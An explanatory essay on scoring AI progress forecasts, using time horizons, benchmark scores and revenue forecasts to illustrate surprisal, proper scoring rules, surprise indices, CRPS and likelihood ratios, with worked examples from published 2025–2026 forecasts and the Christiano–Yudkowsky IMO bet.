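# How forecasters can state in advance which AI advances would surprise them

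## What it means for an AI result to surprise a forecaster

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Researchers, company heads, bloggers and professional forecasters predict test scores, revenues, scientific results and the date when machines will match people at most kinds of work, and they are often surprised. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of such forecasts, including his own, with what happened, and found that nearly every group had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, generalists chosen for their strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies were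 at $100 billion by July.

A forecaster should learn something from a miss like that, but how much depends on what she expected and how confident she was. Many people with strong opinions about AI have never written down either.

### A prediction that fits every result

A forecast can be so vague that very different results would all seem to confirm it. Suppose a forecaster, Nora, says in December that she expects "big progress in mathematics next year", when the best AI system solves 5% of the problems on a hard mathematics benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, such as FrontierMath, which consists of several hundred very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. If the best score a year later is 10%, Nora can say that it doubled. If it is 50%, she can say that it rose tenfold, and if it is 95%, she can say that AI systems have nearly finished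 the test.

It is hard to think of a score that would count against Nora's forecast. Even if the score were 5%, she could point to a new theorem somewhere and say that was the progress she meant. Since she is never wrong, nobody should be impressed when she is right, and nobody could show that a result had surprised her.

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) observes that sceptics and enthusiasts both avoid claims that events could refute. For example, sceptics will say that AIs can never reason, but not that an AI will never beat a human at Go. Enthusiasts will say that AIs will be as smart as PhDs, but not that one will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley.

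Better-known forecasters also make predictions that are hard to test. A collection of public forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*, includes Elon Musk's guess that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure". He defined it as smarter than any human at anything, but gave no test for whether a system met that definition. In the same collection, Bindu Reddy puts "true AGI that will automate work" at least 18 months away. AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Because her forecast specifies "true" AGI, anyone defending it can say that a system that arrives sooner doesn't count.

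### Numbers, and rules for reading them

Nora tries again, naming the benchmark and the date, 31 December. She gives a 10% chance of a best score below 20%, a 40% chance of one between 20% and 40%, a 40% chance of one between 40% and 70%, and a 10% chance of anything higher. The probabilities a forecaster gives to all the possible outcomes are called a forecast distribution. Nora's median is 40%, which means she thinks the score is equally likely to land above or below that figure. Her 10th percentile is 20%, because she gives a 10% chance to a lower score, and her 90th percentile is 70%, because she gives a 10% chance to a higher one.

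Now the three scores come apart. A result of 50% would be ordinary. Results of 10% and 95% would each land in a region to which she gave one chance in ten, and they would surprise her in opposite directions. (Turning "one chance in ten" into an amount of surprise takes a formula, which the next section supplies.)

The width of the distribution matters as much as its middle. Carlini asked his readers for ranges they were 90% sure of, including one for the share of human entrants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that these ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half could be right, whatever happened, even though anyone could have answered 0 to 100. The readers, as a group, were therefore too sure of themselves, and this could be known before the contest took place.

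Nora also needs resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether a predicted event has happened. Suppose she forecasts that "an AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026". These problems are a short list of famous problems in mathematics that carry a large cash prize. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, so the forecast will stay open unless her criteria count the announcement as a solution.

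The rules for a test score also have to cover the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during the test. A model that can run its own programs may solve problems that it would fail unaided. Carlini's questionnaire allows any tools, as long as no human helps.

Even careful organisers have trouble scoring forecasts. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people registered forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. The survey's starting score for FrontierMath, about 25%, came from OpenAI's own test of its model o3, but the final score came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 had scored only 18.7%. The maintainers of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, changed most of its tasks halfway through the year. The question of whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion was never resolved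 because OpenAI dropped the category.

### Three things that people call surprise

When someone calls an AI result surprising, they may mean that it broke with a measured trend, that they had given it a low probability, or that it astonished the public. These often happen together, which is probably why people confuse them, but each can happen without the others.

Forecasters need a series of measurements to identify a break from a trend. One widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model with a time horizon of three hours at 80% succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, plots the time horizons of successive models. A capability jump would appear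 on this plot as a point, or a run of points, well above the trend line through the earlier ones.

The break is in the series, though, and may not extend to anything else. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons measured on tidy test tasks greatly overstate what AI does in messy real work. By his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the horizon in that data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would imply.

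In November 2026 METR published evidence of a break in another series. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The interval is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation. But the estimate depends on unreleased Anthropic models, and outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

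This surprised some forecasters but not others. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings implied AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their group, the AI Futures Project, had published probability distributions for that factor. Even the most aggressive, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that it would be 1.7 or more by November. The group acknowledged that the result was a big surprise by its own forecasts.

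The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that neither of METR's main conclusions surprised him. He noted that Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for a model released six weeks earlier. So a break from trend may not surprise a particular person. The two reactions do not carry equal weight, though, because anyone can look up the 4%, while a claim to have expected a result is only as credible as the dated number behind it.

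A forecaster who describes surprise in words, without a probability, leaves the meaning ambiguous even when the description comes in advance. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz writes that if nobody slows development down, it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" to reach the end of 2028 without something close to an AI that can replace a company's human researchers. One reader may read that as a 25% probability and another as 5%. If 2028 does end that way, the first reader should conclude that Mowshowitz was mildly unlucky, and the second that he got something seriously wrong.

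A forecaster can be badly surprised when no trend has broken. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His explanation is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, and that he therefore often placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new one simply carried on. (He wrote this twelve days before METR reported a further acceleration at Anthropic, so the steady line may not hold for every company.)

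Whether the 40% score at the end of 2025 was a surprise depended on the forecaster. It was already higher than Todd's forecast for a year later. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 40%, almost exactly the actual result of 40.7%. (The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the median in such a survey as the median of each forecaster's own median.) Epoch AI's analyst had expected a score clearly above 50% and was disappointed.

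An AI result can astonish the public even when there was no measured trend or forecast for it to contradict. In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that computers can solve certain problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on it. Nobody tracks how often famous conjectures are disproved, so the claims broke no trend. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* includes an interview with three computer scientists who are helping to organise an independent review of the claims. Ramamohan Paturi, who had co-proposed the hypothesis about 25 years earlier, was surprised, while Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted it for years, felt vindicated. But Williams could have thought the hypothesis was very likely false and still have given a tiny probability to a machine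 disproving it in 2026.

Forecasters can also be badly wrong about AI progress without the public being surprised. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Public concern is only a rough proxy for surprise, but such a low percentage suggests that most Americans were not astonished.

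### Stating, updating and holding still

A forecaster learns that her picture of AI was off only from a result that is surprising in the middle sense, meaning that she had given it a low probability. Using this sense of surprise involves three tasks.

Nora has to say beforehand what would surprise her. Her second attempt does this for a single score, but she would also need to do it for everything else her view of AI depends on.

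When the result arrives, the forecaster has to change her mind by the right amount. After METR's report, Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed their forecasts a lot. In August he had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That is roughly the point at which a company would sooner dismiss its human researchers than its AI ones. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Mowshowitz made only minor changes. Both responses could be reasonable given where each started, and one could check whether they were if both starting points were given as numbers.

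Then Nora has to leave her prediction unchanged. Suppose the score is 95%. She might say that she had been thinking of harder problems, that the answers must have leaked into the training data, or that solving set problems was never real mathematics. Any of these may be true, but she is choosing among them after seeing the score. Hindsight bias also makes her memory unreliable, since people who know an outcome tend to overstate how likely they had thought it was.

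People base safety measures on AI forecasts. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for the risk that AI takes over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks grow. A company that expects slow progress will schedule its safeguards for later. Mowshowitz adds that a plan that works only if the decisive events come in 2027 is no better than one that assumes they will not. Planners therefore need the whole probability distribution, since a single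 date doesn't show how likely the events are to come earlier or later.

The other difficulty is that AI forecasters get few chances to find out whether they were right, while weather forecasters find out every day. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field that ends with about ten predictions, had by its own count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses on its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, which is fewer than nine results a year. The AI Digest survey had eleven questions about 2025, ten of which were resolved.

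Ten answers are too few to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones reliably. A forecaster who says "80% sure" ten times a year, but is right only 60% of the time in the long run, will still get eight or more right in about one year out of six, while a well-calibrated forecaster will get fewer than eight right in about one year out of three. These figures assume that the questions are independent, but a fast year in AI raises scores in mathematics, coding and computer use together, so ten answers may carry only as much information as four or five independent ones. A forecaster who records only whether she was right or wrong loses most of that information. If Nora's median was 40%, for example, she would record scores of 41% and 95% alike as "higher than expected".

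## How to measure surprise from a stated forecast

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published forecasts for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The first was for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by 31 December. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, with 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. She forecast four other quantities in the same post, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores on 37 benchmarks into one number.

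| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Value in January | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 4 h 49 min | 15 h | 24 h | about 40 h |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, top score | 154 | none given | 169 | none given |
| Annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
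| Americans naming computers or technology as the top issue | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | +4.4 | −10 | +4 | +8 |

Each row has a date and a starting value, and most have a range, so a reader can work out how surprised Cotra should be if METR reports, for example, a horizon of 41, 100 or 400 hours. Several methods can convert these results into an amount of surprise, and they give the most different answers for the longest horizons.

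### Scoring a single probability

The easiest case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the horizon will exceed 40 hours. Cotra's 80th percentile is 40 hours, which implies a 20% chance that it will.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. Cotra gave a 20% probability that the horizon would pass 40 hours, so her score is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, if it does and 0.2², or 0.04, if it doesn't.

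The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Since probabilities are below 1, the logarithm is negative, and flipping its sign gives the surprisal:

surprisal = log₂(1/p)

With a base-2 logarithm, surprise is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Cotra's 20% gives log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. For comparison, UMSL's *What good are bits, bytes, and a handful of coins?* lists a correct guess on a true-or-false question at 1 bit, a correct guess among four choices at 2 bits, and a seven on a pair of dice at about 2.6 bits.

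Surprisal distinguishes unlikely events from very unlikely ones more clearly than the Brier score does. In the same January post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. She gave 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control over some population of AI systems. Her Brier score would be 0.81 if the first happened and 0.99 if the second did, a modest difference given that she thought the second twenty times less likely. The surprisals would be 3.3 bits and 7.6 bits. Surprisal is therefore the better measure of how surprising a rare event is. But if a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, her surprisal is infinite, and her average stays infinite however good her other forecasts are.

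Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. The proof for the logarithmic score is short. Suppose she believes the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, but reports q₁, q₂ and so on. By her own lights, her expected score is the sum of pᵢ ln qᵢ. Subtract the expected score of an honest report, and what she gains by misreporting is

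Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only when x is 1. So the gain is at most

Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ = 1 − 1 = 0

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects a worse score if any probability q she states differs from the probability p she believes. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, her expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p.

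Some reasonable-looking scoring rules give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, instead of its square, a forecaster who thought an event was 60% likely would do best by reporting 100%. A tournament that used such a rule would get many overconfident forecasts, and the organisers couldn't tell whether the forecasters believed them.

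A good score may still show no skill. Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013) explain in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* that I. J. Good's version of the logarithmic score, which he discussed in 1952, includes a term meant to stop forecasters from gaining in the long run by repeating the average frequency. For AI forecasts, the closest thing to an average frequency is usually the existing trend. If anyone could have given the result the same probability as Cotra did by extending the trend, her low surprisal is no evidence of special insight.

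### Rare results that surprise nobody

A result that a forecaster expected can still have a high surprisal (improbability on a logarithmic scale) if it is reported precisely enough, so surprisal alone doesn't measure surprise. Cotra gave a 30% chance to a time horizon between 15 and 24 hours, and METR reports horizons to the minute. If she thought all 540 minutes in that range equally likely, each had a chance of about 1 in 1,800, so a report of exactly 19 hours 12 minutes would have a surprisal of 10.8 bits. That is far more than the 2.3 bits for a horizon above 40 hours, even though 19 hours is the sort of result she expected.

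The 10.8 bits come from dividing the forecast into single minutes. The outcome had to fall on one of them, and each was improbable. Surprisals are comparable only if everyone divides the forecast the same way.

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a measure that separates rare events from surprising ones. His surprise index divides the sum of the squared probabilities of all the outcomes by the probability of the one that happened:

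surprise index = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pᵢ

The numerator is the probability that the forecaster should expect, on average, to have given to whatever happens. An index above 1 means that she gave the actual outcome a lower probability than that. John D. Cook's *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) gives two examples. If there are N equally likely outcomes, the numerator and denominator are both 1/N, so the index is 1 however large N is, and no outcome is surprising. If the forecast is of how many legs a randomly chosen person has, the numerator, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, is close to 1 because nearly everyone has two. The index is then about 1 for two legs and very large for any other number.

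Cotra's percentiles divide the possible horizons into four ranges, with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.26. Dividing that sum by the probability of the range where the result falls gives Weaver's index, which is 0.87 for either middle range and 1.3 for a horizon above 40 hours. By this measure, a horizon above 40 hours would barely surprise her, which seems right for a result she gave a 20% chance.

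Good generalised the index in 1956. *On Surprise Indices Related to Univariate Discrete and Continuous Distributions* (Ghosh and Cooper, 2023) describes two of his versions. One, for continuous quantities, replaces the probabilities with heights of the forecaster's probability curve, so the index is the average height divided by the height at the actual result. The other replaces the ordinary average with a geometric one, calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back.

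The logarithm of the geometric version, in bits, is the surprisal of the result minus the surprisal that the forecaster expected on average. That average is the entropy of her forecast, and *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* (2014) likewise describes entropy as average surprise. For Cotra's four ranges the entropy is 1.97 bits. A horizon above 40 hours would have a surprisal of 2.32 bits, about a third of a bit more than she should have expected.

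Ghosh and Cooper acknowledge two criticisms of the index: the choice of numerator is arbitrary, and regrouping the outcomes can drastically change the index's value. The second criticism applies to Cotra's forecast because her top group runs from 40 hours to infinity.

### What three percentiles leave out

Cotra's percentiles give a 20% chance to a METR result above 40 hours, which is 2.3 bits of surprise. We can't calculate anything more specific from them, whether METR reports 41 hours or 400. Yet 41 hours would mean a slightly fast year, while 400 hours, which is ten full-time weeks of skilled human work, would mean that AI progress had far exceeded her expectations.

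To tell these apart, someone has to fill in the rest of the curve. One common choice is a lognormal curve, which is an ordinary bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale, so that doubling the horizon always counts as the same distance. A lognormal with its median at 24 hours and its 80th percentile at 40 has a standard deviation, or sigma, of about 0.6 in natural logarithms. It puts the 20th percentile at 14.4 hours, close to Cotra's 15. It gives just under 1% to horizons above 100 hours, or about 6.7 bits. (If she would have been just as surprised by an equally extreme result on the low side, the probability doubles and the figure falls by one bit.)

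This lognormal curve is only an illustration. Cotra didn't publish it, and her three numbers don't require it. A curve with heavier tails can have the same median and 80th percentile. The table compares the lognormal with one such curve, a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom on the same logarithmic scale. The first three score columns give the surprisal of a horizon at least as long as the one named, and the last gives a score explained below.

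| Result | Cotra's percentiles alone | Lognormal curve | Heavier-tailed curve | CRPS under the lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits | 0.2 doublings |
| 41 hours | 2.3 bits | 2.4 bits | 2.4 bits | 0.5 doublings |
| 100 hours | 2.3 bits | 6.7 bits | 4.8 bits | 1.6 doublings |
| 400 hours | 2.3 bits | 19.1 bits | 7.3 bits | 3.6 doublings |

The two curves are nearly identical up to 41 hours, but at 400 hours one gives the result a probability of 1 in 560,000 and the other 1 in 160. Under the first curve, the result would be close to a proof that Cotra's picture of AI was wrong. Under the second, it would be a bad miss that a busy forecaster might see a few times in a lifetime. Cotra's published numbers aren't enough to tell which curve applies.

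The lognormal makes distant results so surprising because of its shape. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) includes a proof that, for a bell-curve forecast, the surprisal computed from the height of the curve is a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance from the centre. A lognormal is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where 400 hours is about twice as far from 24 as 100 hours is, so the squared part is about four times as large. Few AI forecasters would defend odds of 1 in 560,000 on any result a year away, but anyone who fits a lognormal for convenience attributes those odds to the forecaster.

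The grouping problem affects the surprise index too. With Cotra's four ranges, a 100-hour result has an index of 1.3. Splitting the top range at 100 hours and giving the upper part the lognormal's 1% probability raises the index for the same result to about 27.

An informal poll of METR staff also had no question about 100 hours, so it can't be used to check the tail. The prediction-market page *best metr time horizons in 2026* records the average probabilities from about a dozen respondents as 68% that the end-of-year horizon will be more than 16 hours and 29% that it will be more than 32. The lognormal fitted to Cotra's numbers gives 75% and 32%, which are fairly close to the staff averages in the middle of the distribution.

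Two other measures use the whole curve. The simpler is the percentile at which the result falls. Under the lognormal, 41 hours falls at the 81st percentile and 100 hours at the 99th. A percentile doesn't depend on how finely the outcomes are divided, and it's easy to pool across very different questions. If a forecaster is well calibrated, her percentiles should spread evenly in the long run, with a fifth of results below her 20th percentile and a fifth above her 80th. But percentiles alone are a poor way to grade her, because she can be perfectly calibrated with ranges too wide to be useful.

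The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, also takes account of how wide the forecast was and how far off it was. Take every possible threshold x, and let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of x or less. Let H(x) be 1 if the result did turn out to be x or less, and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

Each squared term is a Brier score for the question "will the result be x or less?", and the integral adds them up over all thresholds x. Since each Brier score is proper, so is their sum. If the forecaster names a single value with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the result. Williamson and colleagues used the ranked probability score, an older equivalent for ordered categories such as bands of temperature.

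The table gives the CRPS in doublings of the time horizon. Unlike surprisal, the CRPS grows roughly linearly with distance once the result is far into the tail. A result of 400 hours, for example, is two doublings beyond 100 and scores two doublings worse. The CRPS is therefore much less sensitive to the shape of the tail, which makes it better for ranking forecasters who never described their tails but worse for measuring surprise. A forecaster who gave a result a 1% chance may get nearly the same CRPS as one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance.

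A forecaster who wants to measure her surprise later has to state the tails of her forecast. Cotra could have done this in one more line, for example by giving her probability of a horizon above 100 hours or her 95th and 99th percentiles.

### The March revision

Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (5 March 2026), Cotra called her January expectations for software engineering much too conservative. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. She now guessed that by the end of the year AI agents would have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on the kind of software tasks that METR uses, if METR could measure it.

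The new figure is close to what a faster trend would imply. Cotra explained in Planned Obsolescence that time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She had raised that to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate, a time horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 87 hours in ten months or 106 in eleven. Cotra was unsure in January which trend to extend but had mostly decided by March.

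Her January forecast doesn't give a probability for the 12-hour estimate, because it covered only the end of December. Twelve hours would have been a low result for that date, below her 20th percentile, but the estimate came early enough to change her mind. A steady climb from 4 hours 49 minutes in mid-January to her median of 24 hours in December would have passed about 6 hours in early March, so Opus 4.6 was at twice the expected level. If she had also written down a forecast for the spring, she could have scored the estimate against it.

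The measurement was also very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 6 hours that a steady climb would have reached and all three of Cotra's percentiles for December. As a ratio, the interval is wider than the lognormal's 95% range for her whole forecast, which runs from about 7 to 79 hours. The estimate alone therefore could not show that she had been wrong. Cotra said she didn't take the number literally, and she put more weight on the individual tasks. The suite had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. She also cited agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler from detailed specifications.

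Her revised forecast, "over 100 hours", is harder to score than the original because it has no probability or range and depends on a measurement she doubted METR could make. The January version had a milder form of this problem. She described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, but "probably around 40 hours" in reality, which mixes a forecast of what METR would report with a forecast of the true horizon.

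That distinction may decide how the forecast is scored. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. It described its June figures, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. If METR publishes nothing firmer by 31 December, the only outcome to score would be "at least 16 hours", to which Cotra gave a little under 80%. The surprisal would be about 0.4 bits, whether the true horizon was 17 hours or 400. The score would therefore show little surprise, even though Cotra repeated in August, in *hurtling through 2026* (2026), that the horizon forecast had looked clearly too conservative by early March.

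Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has held up much better. Her median was 169, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. Growth of 15.5 points a year, the rate Cotra cited in January, would have taken the index from 154 to about 164 by then, so the index was slightly ahead of that pace, although Epoch AI's values shift a little between editions. At the same rate, the last two points would take six or seven weeks, if a company releases a stronger model in time. Because she gave no other percentiles for the index, any result above or below 169 has a surprisal of 1 bit.

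One index score can hide larger errors in its parts. Cotra worked out that 169 corresponded to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, and guessed that the real score would be nearer 80%. The best score had already passed both figures by September. (Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June, so the corrections may account for some of that.)

### What one result shows about a forecaster

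Suppose METR finds a way to measure long horizons and reports 45 hours, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see a result above her 80th percentile one time in five. A forecaster whose ranges are much too low might see this two times in five, which is only twice as often. The result would therefore be only weak evidence that Cotra's ranges are too low.

Checking whether a forecaster's ranges are reliable takes many results. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours should contain the outcome 60% of the time. Distinguishing a forecaster whose 60% ranges contain 60% of outcomes from one whose ranges contain only 40% takes nearly forty independent results, given the usual 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the good forecaster and 80% chance of detecting the bad one. Cotra gave four ranges in January, and at four a year she would need more than nine years. Williamson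 and colleagues tested whether measures of surprise could detect mistakes in a statistical model of doctors' skills. They used between 50 and 1,000 simulated cases, and even then the ranked probability score produced some small false alarms about the correct model.

A single result can discredit a forecast only if the forecaster gave that result almost no chance. If Cotra had given a horizon above 400 hours a probability of one in a million, one such result would be enough to discard her forecast. This is another reason to state probabilities for extreme outcomes, though it also explains why a forecaster who cares about her reputation might leave them out.

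The count of forty assumes independent results. If instead n errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Five benchmark forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones. Adding more questions helps less and less, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

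Cotra's forecasts for 2025 show how this can happen. In December 2024 she registered predictions for five benchmarks, and she overestimated progress on all of them except FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to about 24% a week after she answered. The pattern isn't strong evidence on its own, because at least four of five independent errors would fall on the same side three times in eight. But for 2026, Cotra explicitly linked the benchmarks. She predicted that FrontierMath's hardest tier, and any other benchmark in the Epoch index that was far from its ceiling, would reach whatever score an index value of 169 implied. Scoring those benchmarks separately would count one forecast several times.

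She expected revenue of about $17 billion for 2025, little more than half the actual figure, even though her benchmark forecasts for that year were too optimistic. Asking about different subjects can therefore add more information than asking about another benchmark. The answers still aren't fully independent, since better models also sell better.

The surprisals of two events add up if the events are independent, but if they are correlated, the sum can be far too high. Cotra gave 10% to the near-full automation of AI research in 2026, and 5% to an AI that outperforms the world's best expert in every field. Their surprisals add up to 7.6 bits, which corresponds to a 1 in 200 chance of both happening. But she wrote that the second event would come about mainly through the first. If so, the second would almost always be accompanied by the first, and the chance of both was only slightly below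 5%, or a little over 4.3 bits. To score the pair properly, a reader needs her probability for the second event given the first, which she would also have to write down in advance.

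## How far a surprising result should change a forecaster's mind

Suppose a forecaster gave a 5% chance to something that then happens. Her surprisal is 4.3 bits, but she can't work out from that number what to believe instead. If the only serious alternative to her view implied a 1% chance, she should now trust her own view more than before, because it implied a higher chance of what happened. She has reason to abandon it only if some other plausible view gave the event a much higher probability.

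### Odds and likelihood ratios

Take two views of AI progress, A and B, and a result R. We can write the probability that A is correct and R happens in two ways:

P(A) × P(R | A) = P(R) × P(A | R)

The bar means "given", so P(R | A) is the probability of the result if A is correct. The same equation holds for B. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(R) and leaves

P(A | R) / P(B | R) = P(A) / P(B) × P(R | A) / P(R | B)

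The odds of view A against view B after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability A gave to the result divided by the probability B gave to it. The base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio is B's surprisal minus A's.

If both views gave the result the same probability, however small, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. A result that two forecasters each gave a 1% chance has a surprisal of 6.6 bits for both, but gives them no new reason to prefer one view to the other. It would favor the view of a third forecaster who expected it over both of theirs.

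### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how smoothly AI would progress. In the transcript (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky calls one new result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view and says that another, from a system called EfficientZero that learns Atari games, would be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" if true. Both remarks are claims about likelihood ratios, but nobody can check them without knowing what probability Christiano had given each result.

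Christiano and Yudkowsky both put a probability on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a yearly contest in which high-school students get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. About the top 8% win gold. According to Epoch AI (2025), gold required four complete solutions in three of the previous ten years and five in the others. Christiano published the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold within the time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

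A forecast of "at least 16%" is awkward to score because the forecaster can later claim to have meant 50%. Christiano thought that if Yudkowsky had a higher figure in mind, he should state it in advance, so that Christiano would gain more if no AI won gold. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky about this and afterwards treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

| Outcome by 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
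|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2 in favour of Yudkowsky | 1 bit |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 1.10 in favour of Christiano | 0.13 bits |

An observer who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should move to 67% confidence in Yudkowsky's if an AI wins gold, but only to 52% in Christiano's if none does. The second shift is smaller because both men thought gold unlikely, so they gave its absence similar probabilities.

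In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-level IMO scores. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI, which had not entered, evaluated its own. Christiano later confirmed that a prediction market on the question should resolve to yes, so Yudkowsky won his bit.

Anyone could have worked out in 2022 that the question would probably yield very little evidence. On Yudkowsky's view, there was a 16% chance of gaining 1 bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13, so he should have expected to gain

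0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits

By Christiano's own probabilities, the expected gain for his side was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or 0.04 bits. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 between the two forecasters, which is 4.3 bits, would have taken about a hundred independent questions like this one. If one had said 10% and the other 60%, a single question would have yielded about 1 bit on average, some twenty times as much.

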